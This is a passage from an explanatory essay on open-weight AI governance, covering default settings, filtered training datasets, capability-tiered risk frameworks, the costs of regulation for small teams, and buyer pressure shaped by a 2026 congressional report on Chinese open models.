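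People follow defaults without having to make a choice. 10a Labs found that 30% of the applications it identified used one family of uncensored models, mainly because a popular installation service offered that family by default. The number of new applications was also more closely related to how easy models were to install than to how many were available. Defaults could also help safety if training software added refusal examples unless the user turned them off, or if popular public datasets were filtered before release.

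Filtered datasets look more promising than safe settings in fine-tuning software, because anyone can change those settings in seconds. Few people assemble their own pretraining data, so a filter in a widely used dataset would affect everyone who trained on it and everyone who later adapted their models. Makers of public datasets often leave out websites full of adult or toxic material, though they have no common standard. Filters for dangerous science are much less established, and no study has measured how many developers would keep such a filter if they had the choice.

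Model cards and licences probably spread because developers could mostly generate them with software or copy them, and neither requires any change in training. A filtered dataset would be just as easy to adopt but would constrain what a model learns. Someone still has to build and maintain the filter, but its users don't each have to do that work themselves.

### What stricter rules would cost

Open-weight developers have good reasons to resist rules written for large closed labs. Outside researchers can examine and retrain an open model without the maker's permission, and much of what the public knows about safety training comes from such work. Huang and colleagues measured the safety tax on open-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could test them, and Rosati and colleagues did so and found problems. After DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers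 could study a model close to the frontier. Open models also spread control of the technology beyond a few companies.

Small teams can't afford a large lab's safety programme. Filtering training data takes little computing power, but somebody has to label examples, choose the threshold and check which capabilities the model has lost. A university group with one grant couldn't assign staff to retrain its model to test for worst-case misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Requiring all this work before every release would favour the largest labs, which critics also say of an industry-run standards body.

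The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tries to answer this objection by basing developers' duties on how capable their models are. Models that surpass the best closed ones would need outside audits and continuous monitoring, and models well below the frontier would need only simple tests and self-governance. The framework also compares each model with what people can already get elsewhere, because releasing an open model adds little risk if its abilities are already cheap and easy to find.

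This comparison is sensible for any one release, but it can recreate the collective-action problem. Suppose five labs have each built a model that could help a criminal equally well. Once one lab releases its model, each of the other four can truthfully say that its own release would add almost no risk. The first lab can make nearly the same argument if it expects the others to follow. A threshold based on what the model can do, regardless of what rivals have released, avoids this problem but may hold back releases that would have made no difference. Either way, a small team that adapts an existing model for a harmless purpose adds so little risk that burdening it would achieve little.

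Casper and colleagues also argue that private developers have little incentive to research lasting safeguards for open models. The work is hard, its results protect other people, and enough retraining has defeated every safeguard so far. Public funding or shared research could therefore help more than another pledge.

### Pressure from buyers

Companies that build products on open-weight models could reward the developers who train them carefully. The best recent evidence on what these buyers want comes from a US congressional investigation of Chinese open-weight models. Two Republican committee chairs published its report in November 2026. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as leading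 American systems.

CAISI's price comparison helps explain the appeal. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best US models. It was cheaper to use than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, expects companies to keep putting a low initial price ahead of safety, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

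The chairs want government to change which models buyers choose. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, listing the AI components in each product, testing Chinese models systematically, and building American open-weight alternatives. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigators had also examined whether companies face a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill Congress was already considering, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

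A ban based on a model's country of origin would give developers little reason to adopt training constraints. Chinese labs would lose federal contracts and American labs would keep them, whether or not they filtered their data carefully. Purchasing rules would reward safer training only if buyers asked for evidence of it, such as a test showing that a model still lacks dangerous knowledge after retraining. Systematic testing and a list of components could provide part of that evidence if buyers applied the same standard to models from every country.

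Buyers also have more reason to pay for a model that resists hijacking than for one that is hard to use against other people, because a hijacked model could expose their own data. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in autumn 2026, using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks did not choose the attacker's model, and none of their purchasing decisions could have made its developer more careful.
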